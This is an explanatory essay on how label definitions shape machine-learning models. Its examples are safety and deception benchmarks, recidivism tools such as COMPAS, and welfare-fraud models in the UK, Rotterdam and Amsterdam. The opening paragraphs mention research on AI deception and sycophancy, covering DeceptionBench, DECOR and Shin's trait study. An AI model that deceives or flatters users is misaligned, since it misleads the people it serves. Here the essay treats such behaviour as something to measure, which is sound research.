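*Paved with True Intents* (2026) tests whether new human labels improve a safety classifier. People rated prompts from an existing safety dataset on a four-point scale of harm, and the researchers reduced these ratings to two values. They trained the same kind of classifier on the old labels and on the new ones. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.800 with the old labels and 0.811 with the new ones. The gain is small, and the two-value labels no longer show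 which prompts people had rated near the middle of the scale.

"Deceptive" has similar problems. A language model assigned the labels in DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios that might lead a model to deceive. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts relabelled 600 scenarios using a written theory with three forms of deception: inventing facts, leaving out important risks, and using vague wording to hide a problem. Their agreement (kappa) on the models' replies was 0.93 in economic scenarios and 0.55 in educational ones. The paper presents the generally high agreement as support for the labels' objectivity, but both experts applied the same theory. Someone who counts only false statements as deception would still reject some of the labels.

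A label may also record what a researcher tried to cause rather than what happened. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, studied 720 replies, half of them written under prompts meant to produce traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. According to a model judge, only 61% of those replies showed the trait. A small purpose-built detector was better than a large language model at identifying which replies came from such prompts (AUC 0.80 against 0.72), but worse at identifying which replies showed the trait (0.69 against 0.81). When both gave their answers in the same format, their ranking no longer reversed between the two labels, though the gap between them still depended on the label. The large model may also have had an advantage on the trait label, because another model had assigned it.

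Disputed definitions are common in tests of language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% included a definition of what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, "harmlessness" being one example, so about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks included any evidence of construct validity.

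Whether a definition is contested is also a matter of judgement. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, the average kappa across all the review's questions was 0.52. The 47.8% is therefore a rough figure, and other experts might have classified some definitions differently.

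## Recidivism prediction and the meaning of reoffending

Whether someone counts as having reoffended depends on which records are used, although police, court and prison records, with their dates and legal categories, look firmer than an annotator's opinion of a rude message. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) followed people who left US state prisons in 2012. Within five years, police had arrested 71% of them, and 46% had gone back to prison.

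### One cohort and nine rates

The National Academies' *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022) gives three measures for this cohort, each at three points in time:

| Event | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest for a new crime | 36.8% | 61.5% | 70.8% |
| Conviction for a new crime | 22.9% | 45.0% | 54.4% |
| Return to prison for any reason | 19.9% | 38.6% | 45.8% |

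The recidivism rate of the same cohort ranges from 20% to 71%, depending on which event counts as reoffending and how long the follow-up period is. Missing data may explain part of the difference between the rows, because the conviction figures cover 31 of the 34 states and the return-to-prison figures only 21, according to the introduction reprinted in LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021).

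The choice of label can also change how groups compare. After one year, the arrest rate was higher for Hispanic people (38.9%) than for White people (35.1%), but after five years it was lower (66.9% against 69.5%). Black people had a higher five-year arrest rate than White people (74.0% against 69.5%), but the same share of each group (20.1%) had returned to prison after one year. A developer could therefore find a gap between Black and White people in labels based on five-year arrests and none in labels based on one-year returns to prison.

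Researchers also have to decide whom to follow. Someone who repeatedly goes to prison is more likely to be released in any given year, so a release cohort contains many people with a high risk of returning. In data from 17 states, 46% of a typical release cohort returned within five years. When researchers instead sampled from everyone who had been in prison over a longer period, and counted each person once, the figure was 27%. The National Academies cite a government health programme and a student magazine that applied release-cohort rates to all former prisoners.

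### What the records count

Each of these measures combines what a person did with what officials did about it. The National Academies give the example of two people who commit the same crime, one of whom lives in an area with more police. Police may arrest that person and never learn of the other's crime. Arrests also depend on whether victims report crimes and how closely parole officers supervise people.

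An arrest can be the wrong label for reoffending because police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people. Using convictions instead excludes many wrongful arrests, but also real offences for which a witness wouldn't testify or a prosecutor dropped the charge. The National Academies say that nobody knows which problem is larger. State records lack the outcome of about 30% of arrests, so researchers often can't check what happened after an arrest.

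Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a statistic. If police wrongly arrested as many people in the cohort as they missed, 71% would be the true rate of reoffending. The arrest data would then be good enough for a government that wanted to know the rate, but not for a developer training a model, because a model learns from individual labels, and everyone whom police wrongly arrested or missed would be mislabeled.

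Returns to prison include technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions such as failing a drug test, missing a meeting or not paying a fee. Officials often record a new crime as a technical violation, because returning someone to prison for breaking parole can be the simplest response. In a study of more than 265,000 violations in California in 2003 and 2004, 65% involved behaviour that allegedly broke the state's criminal code, and 35% were purely technical. A reoffending label that includes all of these violations therefore counts missed meetings as crimes, while one that excludes them all misses many alleged crimes. Developers usually can't use the databases to separate the purely technical violations from the alleged crimes.

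Comparing two imperfect labels can still be informative. The National Academies describe research by Harding and colleagues, who found that imprisonment affected whether people later returned to prison but not whether they were convicted of a new crime. The researchers traced the difference to technical violations. If they had used only the prison label, they could have concluded that imprisonment made people commit more crimes.

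The label "violent" also depends on how it is defined. Police arrested 28.3% of the 2012 cohort for a violent offence within five years. They arrested 21.6% of the cohort for assault and only 0.8% for homicide. The National Academies note that people use "violent offenses" for everything from murder to misdemeanour assault. A judge who hears that someone has a high risk of violence may think of murder when an assault arrest is much more likely.

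The most common arrests were for "other public order" offences, with 48.8% of the cohort arrested for one at least once. This category includes disorderly conduct, breaches of probation or parole, and failure to appear in court. Whether someone missed a court date is usually easy to establish, but whether that counts as reoffending depends on the definition. The Bureau of Justice Statistics includes arrests for failure to appear, but ProPublica left them out when it tested COMPAS, the commercial tool whose scores many US courts and prisons use. COMPAS has a separate scale for the risk of failure to appear. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) says this scale is based largely on earlier missed court dates, current charges for missing court, and unstable housing.

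### What COMPAS predicts

Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) says the tool is meant to help reduce the likelihood that offenders "will re-offend". COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and rank a person against a reference group of other offenders. A score of 4 means that about 60% of the group look riskier and 30% less risky. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

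The guide compares this to insurers predicting which drivers will have accidents that lead to claims. But an insurer has to pay the claims, so its label records what it is worried about. A judge is worried about crimes, and arrests record only some of them.

Northpointe has described what COMPAS predicts in different ways. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Northpointe's guide says the recidivism score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years. In a 2009 validation study, Northpointe counted arrests that involved fingerprinting, a charge and a court filing. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, described the state's version as predicting rearrest for any felony or misdemeanour over two years. In Michigan, the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) defines the violence scale as the likelihood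 of an arrest for a violent felony within three years. Three of these four definitions use arrest as the outcome, while the guide refers to an offence.

### Two kinds of fairness, one label

In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism, and a new arrest within two years as recidivism. It excluded missed court dates, traffic tickets and some breaches of local ordinances, but counted misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. The journalists had to match people to records by name and date of birth, and they found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

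Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black and 23% of White defendants. Among those with a new arrest, it had given a low score to 28% of Black and 48% of White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the argument by Northpointe and others that unequal error rates don't necessarily show bias, and that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. By that standard COMPAS did fairly well. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again.

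Researchers then proved that a tool generally can't satisfy both standards if the groups have different rates of rearrest. Suppose police rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another. A tool flags 60% of the rearrested people in each group, and a flag means the same thing in both, because 60% of the people flagged in each are rearrested. In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who aren't rearrested, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second it flags 30 people, 18 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 12 of the 70 who aren't rearrested, a false positive rate of 17%.

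Both sides in this dispute scored COMPAS against arrests. ProPublica said it used "the same benchmark used by the creators of the algorithm", which was a reasonable way to test the company's claims. But under that benchmark, someone who committed a burglary and was never arrested for it counted as a person who "did not recidivate".

ProPublica's published counts make it possible to see how much this matters. The next table assumes that police wrongly arrested nobody, and that the reoffenders they missed had the same mix of scores as those they caught. The 20% miss rates are invented. (ProPublica also made a mistake in applying the two-year cut-off to recidivists, so even the figures in the top row are not exact.)

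| Assumption | Reoffended (Black / White) | Reoffended, of those flagged (Black / White) | False positive rate (Black / White) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrested every reoffender | 51% / 39% | 63% / 59% | 45% / 23% |
| Police missed 20% of White reoffenders and no Black ones | 51% / 49% | 63% / 74% | 45% / 18% |
| Police missed 20% of Black reoffenders and no White ones | 64% / 39% | 79% / 59% | 35% / 23% |

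If police missed only White reoffenders, the groups would have reoffended at nearly the same rate, and COMPAS would look unfair to Black defendants by both standards. A flagged Black defendant would have been less likely to reoffend than a flagged White one, so Northpointe's defence would fail. If police missed only Black reoffenders, the gap in false positive rates would shrink by almost half, and flagged Black defendants would be much more likely to reoffend than flagged White ones. The arrest records are identical in all three rows, so we can't tell from them which assumption is closest to the truth.

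Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite 2020 work by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell for the point that a biased label can make an algorithm less fair when people judge it by the true outcome. To go beyond this general point, researchers need evidence about which offenders police arrest.

### Who gets arrested for a violent crime

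Fogliato and colleagues looked for such evidence in police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. The reports describe crimes known to the police, including many that never led to an arrest. They kept the almost 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often the offender was arrested.

| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
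|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For assault and robbery, these figures suggest the opposite of what critics of risk scores often argue, which is that the scores exaggerate Black people's risk because police arrest them too readily. The critics' argument may still hold for other crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly find by looking for them.

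Much of the racial gap in arrest rates for assault and robbery comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each of these areas, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state's arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Some racial differences remained within individual police agencies, usually with higher arrest rates for White offenders.

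Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low arrest rates in places where more offenders are Black. One is that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The other is that agencies may record crimes differently or work under different laws about when officers must make an arrest. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers used regression to adjust for the circumstances of each crime, the apparent effect of an offender's race changed in size and even in direction depending on which incidents they included. They warn against treating any single estimate as the effect of race.

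The data also miss unreported crimes. According to a national survey, victims reported only two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If about half of the reported crimes lead to an arrest, police make an arrest in roughly one in five violent crimes. The share of violent offenders who are eventually arrested will be higher, because someone who commits several crimes has several chances of being caught. Suppose each assault known to police carries an independent 26% chance of arrest in Memphis and 54% in Nashville. Someone who commits three such assaults then has a 59% chance of being arrested at least once in Memphis and a 90% chance in Nashville. The label is therefore more likely to identify frequent offenders, but the two cities still differ.

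A statewide tool trained on Tennessee's arrests will probably underestimate the risk of reoffending for the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It could also underestimate the risk for people who commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest, and a judge might then release them too readily. Past arrests, which most tools use as inputs, have the same faults as the future arrests that the tools are meant to predict.

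### Estimating the crimes nobody recorded

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how unrecorded crimes affect four tools in use. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas. They estimated arrest rates for drug offences and drunk driving from a survey of people's own behaviour, and for most other crimes from a survey of victims. Dividing a group's arrests by its arrest rate gives an estimate of its crimes. For example, 100 arrests represent 2,000 crimes if police arrest someone for 5% of them, but 1,000 if the rate is 10%. The researchers then assigned part of the estimated unrecorded crime at random to people in the data, giving more to those with more arrests for the same offence.

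They then compared Black and White people of similar age and the same sex. Among people with similar arrest records, the tools gave Black people scores that were 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher on average. Among people with similar numbers of crimes, including the simulated ones, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points. A researcher who compared only people with similar arrests would have missed most of the disparity.

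The size of the gap depends on the simulation. Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to a single county and had no data on how unrecorded crimes are distributed among individuals. The gap between Black and White people persisted when they varied their assumptions, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. The finding is also close to circular, because they assumed that police arrest some groups more often for the same crimes, and a tool that scores people by their arrests will necessarily give those groups higher scores. The study is more useful for estimating how large the effect could be than for testing whether it exists.

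The two studies cover different crimes, which may explain why they seem to disagree about the direction of racial bias. Fogliato and colleagues studied only violence. Zilka and colleagues included drugs and drunk driving, for which their survey showed higher arrest rates for Black men than for White men. They suspect these offences explain why one tool's scores had a larger racial gap for any new arrest than for violent arrests. An "any arrest" label mixes crimes for which police may arrest too few Black offenders with crimes for which they arrest relatively many, so no single correction for race would fix it.

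### When more information makes a prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when arrests serve as a proxy label for crimes, adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of arrests but make its predictions of crimes worse. This contradicts developers' common assumption that an extra input can only help because a model can ignore it if it is useless.

Their main example is a person's neighbourhood. Suppose Dana and Robin each have two past arrests. Dana has committed four offences in a neighbourhood where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and Robin has committed ten in one where a fifth do. The average is six offences per person in both neighbourhoods. Over the next few years, each person's count moves halfway towards that average, so Dana commits five more offences and Robin eight. We should then expect 2.5 new arrests for Dana (half of five) and 1.6 for Robin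 (a fifth of eight).

Suppose Dana and Robin have the same arrest record, but Dana lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. A model that uses only past arrests gives them the same score. If it also uses their neighbourhoods, it will correctly predict more arrests for Dana. But the same arrest record means fewer crimes in a heavily policed area, because each crime there is more likely to end in an arrest. Anyone who reads the score as a risk of crime will therefore think Dana is the more dangerous of the two, when Robin is.

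The general result compares two models trained on the proxy label. The simple one uses some set of inputs, and the full one adds another input. Both are the best possible predictors of the proxy from their inputs. The proof implies that, measured by average squared error on the true outcome,

error of full model − error of simple model = V − 2C

V is how much the full model's predictions vary among people who look identical to the simple model. C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people, which is positive if people with higher predictions offend more. Both are averages over all such groups. If the label is correct, C equals V, so the difference is −V and the extra input can't make the model worse. The theorem covers the case where the covariance is zero or negative in every group. In that case, the full model is never better, and it is worse whenever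 the extra input changes any predictions. The formula shows it can also be worse when C is positive but less than half of V.

A simpler test applies to models that are linear in the extra input. A developer should leave the input out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with arrests and down with crimes, or the reverse. The developer can measure the relationship with arrests from arrest data, but the relationship with crimes involves unrecorded crimes, so the developer has to rely on assumptions or outside evidence.

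Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models using 25,918 felony-arrest cases from a large US county. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests, and the full model added whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because the true crimes were unknown, the researchers simulated them. The simple model ranked defendants better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people from elsewhere, and the full model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulations don't show which is true of the county, but they show that the decision to include the neighbourhood depends on a fact missing from the data.

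The health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released allow a firmer test because they include a measure of illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one using only current health and the other also using past costs and demographic details. The model that used only current health identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many places the programme had.

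The Tennessee figures suggest that the neighbourhood effect could also run the other way. A Memphis address predicts fewer arrests for the same number of assaults, so if two people have identical records, the one in Memphis may have committed more assaults than the one in Nashville. A model that learned to lower the scores of people from Memphis could then become better at predicting arrests and worse at identifying people who will hurt someone.

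### Arrest for violence as the least biased measure

Some researchers accept that arrest is a poor label but defend arrest for violent crime as "the most unbiased criterion" available. Fogliato and colleagues set out three grounds for this view. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of offenders as victims describe them in surveys. Studies of crimes known to police have found that Black offenders are, if anything, less likely to be arrested than White ones. And police have less discretion over a serious assault than over cannabis possession. The National Academies add some support by noting that people's own accounts of their offending agree better with official records for serious crimes than for minor ones.

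Fogliato and colleagues reply that these figures are averages. Two groups can have similar arrest rates overall even though an offender's chance of arrest varies widely with the city, the crime and the victim. A risk score applies to an individual, and in their data individuals with the same risk of violence can have quite different risks of arrest. The match with victim surveys also covers only four types of violent crime.

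The defence seems right as a comparison, since nothing in these studies points to a less racially biased arrest label, but it doesn't justify reading the score as a probability of violence. It is also weaker for a tool that compares people across a whole state than for one used in a single city, where arrest rates may be more uniform. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most places lack the data to build their own tool.

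Narrowing the label to violence leaves out burglary, fraud and drug dealing, which a court may want to prevent. Arrests for violent crimes are also uncommon. In ProPublica's test, only 20% of the people whom COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime were later arrested for one. The share who committed one could be higher, because many violent crimes go unreported. Developers still have to define violence. ProPublica used an FBI definition that excludes simple assault, which makes up about three quarters of the incidents in the study by Fogliato and colleagues.

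The choice of label also affects arguments about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Some scholars say that making a risk tool treat racial groups more equally makes it less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that these effects are measured in rearrests. If rearrest exaggerates the risk of Black defendants, a constraint that lowers accuracy on rearrest might improve accuracy on actual crime. They conclude from their analysis of the COMPAS data that fairness constraints needn't reduce "the type of accuracy that matters".

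Their objection shows that predicting arrests less accurately doesn't necessarily reduce public safety. But whether a fairness constraint improves predictions of crime depends on which way the label is wrong, and for robbery and assault the police data suggest that rearrest may understate the risk of Black offenders relative to White ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. Without such figures, it is as hard to show that a fairness constraint improves accuracy as it is to show how much public safety it sacrifices.

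Developers can at least describe the label accurately. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the four tools that Zilka and colleagues tested, has a score called "New Criminal Arrest", also known as "New Criminal Activity". A judge could tell only from the first name that the score predicts arrests. Fogliato and colleagues suggest designing tools for one type of crime at a time, as some developers have done for violence between intimate partners. Such a tool would still miss unreported crimes, but it wouldn't rate a person as low-risk just because police rarely make arrests for the crime that person is likely to commit.

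## Fraud detection and the line between error and intent

In law, fraud usually requires an intent to deceive, but a record of a wrong benefit payment looks the same whether the claimant lied or misread a form. Fraud models mostly learn from other labels, such as overpayments, sanctions or officials' suspicions, because these appear in an organisation's files and intent often doesn't.

### When a suspicion is enough

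The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has written rules for telling fraud from error. Every year its reviewers check a random sample of benefit claims, 13,043 of them for the 2025–26 estimates, and sort the overpayments they find into three categories. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) defines them roughly like this:

- *Fraud*: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to understand how this affected the benefit. There is also evidence of fraud or "a suspicion of fraudulent intent".
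- *Claimant error*: the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, but there is no evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent.
- *Official error*: a public body caused the overpayment through a mistake, a delay or a failure to act, and nobody outside it materially contributed.

DWP's fraud category falls between two of the invented benefits office's definitions. It is narrower than *any overpayment*, because it leaves out honest mistakes, and wider than *proven intent*, because a suspicion is enough. A trained investigator looks into each suspicion and tries to resolve it but, unlike a criminal investigator, doesn't have to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. DWP says its estimates are "not a measure of proven fraud".

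Some cases enter the fraud category because the claimant stops responding. If someone hears about the review and doesn't take part, or reports a change and never sends the supporting documents, DWP stops the payments and classes the case as fraud. DWP reasons that a fraudulent claimant is likely to avoid the interview or withhold evidence. But people also fail to respond because they are ill or leave official letters unopened. Under DWP's procedure, the claimant in the invented office who left letters unopened would probably end up in the fraud category after ignoring the review letters too, without anyone having to settle the managers' argument.

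DWP reviews these cases after four months, in case new evidence has arrived. Until recently, this review did not help people who had stopped responding and then reclaimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. The department restarted their payments without further checks, so it had no grounds for removing the fraud label. It now checks their documents and removes the label if the evidence supports the claim. This change reduced the estimate of Universal Credit fraud for 2024–25 by £130 million, equal to about 2% of that year's Universal Credit overpayments.

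How good a proxy overpayment is for fraud also depends on the benefit. The next table combines the totals from the UK's public-spending auditor (NAO, 2026) with figures for two benefits from DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026).

| Overpayments in 2025–26 (£ million) | Fraud | Claimant error | Official error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benefits | 6,800 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Universal Credit | 5,420 | 690 | 610 |
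| State Pension | 0 | 170 | 60 |

By DWP's classification, about 81% of the money overpaid in Universal Credit went to fraud, and almost none of the money overpaid in State Pension did. A developer who used overpayments as fraud labels would therefore have a fairly good proxy for one benefit and a useless one for the other. (The figures count pounds, and the shares of people could be different.)

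The headline overpayment figure for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, depends heavily on what claimants should have known. Claimants have to report an improvement in their needs. DWP includes £660 million of overpayments on this benefit, from all causes, in its headline figures. It excludes another £1,030 million because it would not reasonably have expected those claimants to know they had a change to report. When a condition improves slowly, there is no obvious day to report it, so many of these cases are probably borderline.

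### Rotterdam's "fraud" label

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The city's documents describe the model's target in several ways. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report on the model's development, has "benefit fraud" in its title and lists catching more fraudsters among the project's aims. But the model had to assess whether something about a person's benefit was unlawful. In the pilot, the project team counted a "hit" whenever an investigation led the city to end a benefit or reclaim money. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, describes a score from 0 (a high chance of legality) to 1 (a high chance of illegality).

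The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code and found that the training labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", with "yes fraud" covering both deliberate and unintended violations. Even critics of the model have blurred this difference. Lighthouse Reports itself writes that around 21% of people "have committed some kind of fraud", though the figure refers to violations of any kind. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the model learned from "known fraud cases".

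The city and the consulting firm Accenture built a boosted-tree model made of 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person, such as whether the person is a woman, and each new tree is trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. The model converts the sum of the results into a score. It used 315 inputs, including age, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and referred the top 10% for investigation, although they actually selected about 1,000 people in an average year. Some only had to show documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people with high scores lost their benefits.

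Combining deliberate and unintended violations in one label can change who gets the high scores, because the people who make honest mistakes may not be the people who lie. Suppose a city investigates 100 people who read Dutch well and 100 who read it poorly, with these invented results:

| Group | Honest mistakes | Deliberate violations | Labelled "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Dutch well | 12 | 6 | 18 |
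| Read Dutch poorly | 30 | 3 | 33 |

A model that learns these labels perfectly will give the second group a score of 0.33 and the first group 0.18, even though people in the second group are half as likely to have deceived the city.

Rotterdam's model did give higher scores to people with poor Dutch. Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and left everything else unchanged. About 2.2 times as many people passed the high-risk threshold in the first copy. A label full of honest mistakes could produce this result, but so could investigators who looked harder at migrants. Lighthouse Reports couldn't tell which was responsible, because it never received the labels. (It had the rest of the training data only because the city had accidentally left them in the source code of some charts.)

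### Who was in the training data

Labels existed only for people the city had already investigated. The city had chosen some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some through themed campaigns, which might cover, for example, all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data carried the "fraud" label, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Lighthouse Reports describes how such a mixture can mislead a model. If anonymous tips uncover more violations than themed campaigns do, and more often concern women, the model will associate women with violations even if men and women break the rules equally often.

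The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores, so the model relied on very few examples for its largest effect.

The project team had found another problem, leakage, early on. The first data it received recorded many facts about people as they stood after the investigation. Without those facts, the team had too little information to do better than chance, so it requested more records, which eventually covered about 80,000 people. Better data could fix the leakage, but the team could not have used more records of the same kind to determine which violations were deliberate.

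### What the city's tests found

In the 2017 pilot, the city investigated 151 people with high scores and compared them with a randomly chosen control group. The project report gives the top and bottom rows of this table, and the middle row follows by subtraction.

| Result of the investigation | High scores | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| City ended the benefit | 22% | 9% |
| City reclaimed money but did not end the benefit | about 18% | about 21% |
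| Any hit | about 40% | 30% |

How well the model performed in the pilot depends heavily on which outcome the city considers a success. Compared with random selection, the model found more than twice as many people whose benefits ended and a third more hits overall. It found no more people who only had to repay money, and possibly fewer. None of these outcomes shows whether someone intended to commit fraud. A benefit might end because someone hid that they had moved in with a partner, or because someone started a job and didn't know when to report it.

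The project team concluded that the model worked and was ready for large-scale use. The team estimated that 3,000 investigations a year based on the highest scores could save about €2 million. Lighthouse Reports, which was much less impressed, found internal documents in which the city rated the model as only 50% more accurate than random selection. The curve showing how well the model ranked people lay just above the line for guessing, and the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called it "essentially random guessing".

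The team and the critics tested versions from different years, but their findings are compatible. If 21% of randomly chosen people have violated a rule and the model finds 50% more violators than random selection does, about 32 of every 100 people it selects will have violated one. A city that has to choose 3,000 people anyway may well save money by using the model. But a high score is weak evidence that any one of those people violated a rule, even unintentionally, and weaker evidence that they committed fraud.

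Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 that the model might produce biased results. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* mentions low literacy as an input that could be a proxy for something else. The city suspended the model that year and tried to build a better one, but gave up because it couldn't rule out that inputs such as language skills would reveal people's origins. Van Schie and colleagues say the city stopped in 2023, after Lighthouse Reports published its findings, but according to the register the model had been out of use since early 2022. The register isn't reliable on every point either, since it lists age as not processed by the model, while age ranked first among the inputs in the city's internal evaluations.

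### Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" applications

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year a national childcare benefits scandal came to light. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. Amsterdam wanted to do better, and according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it consulted experts, tested for bias and sought the views of an advisory council that included benefit recipients. The council objected to the project from the start.

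Smart Check screened new welfare applications. Normally a caseworker read each application and sent the doubtful ones to the investigations department, and the model was meant to take over this step. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model designed to let people see how it arrives at a score. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of known addresses, but not age, gender or nationality. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

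The training label was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that its labelling process was open to subjective interpretation. The label recorded a judgement about whether the city should spend time on a case, not whether the applicant had lied or even made a mistake. An application with a strange bank statement may be worth investigating and still turn out to be correct. Figures from a city official suggest that this happens often, since more than half of the investigations of applications found no evidence of wrongdoing.

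*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, describes what happens after the model flags an application. One enforcement officer decides whether it is worth investigating, a second investigates it, and a third employee decides about the benefit. The label corresponds to the first of these decisions, which is made before anyone has established the facts. According to the entry, the model can judge which applications are worth investigating better than a staff member can. Since staff judgements define the label, this can only mean that the model agreed with the enforcement officers more often than the first caseworker did.

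Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged around 7% of the city's beneficiaries. The advisory council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

### The first test and the reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were justified. Lighthouse Reports' analysis of Smart Check gives the rates for the original model:

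| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The third row suggests a bias in favor of non-Dutch applicants, and the other three suggest a bias against them, a conflict much like the one in the dispute over COMPAS. The city chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In the last three rows, "wrongly" means that staff did not consider the application worth investigating, and the table can't show whether they applied the same standard to both groups.

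To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data, making some cases count more than others. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants carry the label. To bring both groups to a rate of 50%, a developer can give each labelled Western case a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each labelled non-Western case a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. The unlabelled cases get the opposite weights, 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. The model then learns from data in which nationality and the label are unrelated.

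Reweighting leaves every label unchanged. It roughly compensates for staff mistakes if staff labelled too many non-Western applications as "investigation-worthy", but it hides a real difference if those applications did contain more problems, perhaps because the forms were harder for people new to the country. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the city had no independent record of which applications were faulty.

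Reweighting worked as intended on the earlier applications. Almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates this pilot to June to August, the register to April to July.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly any more likely to be justified. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

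In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city went back to its caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others.

### How much the label explains

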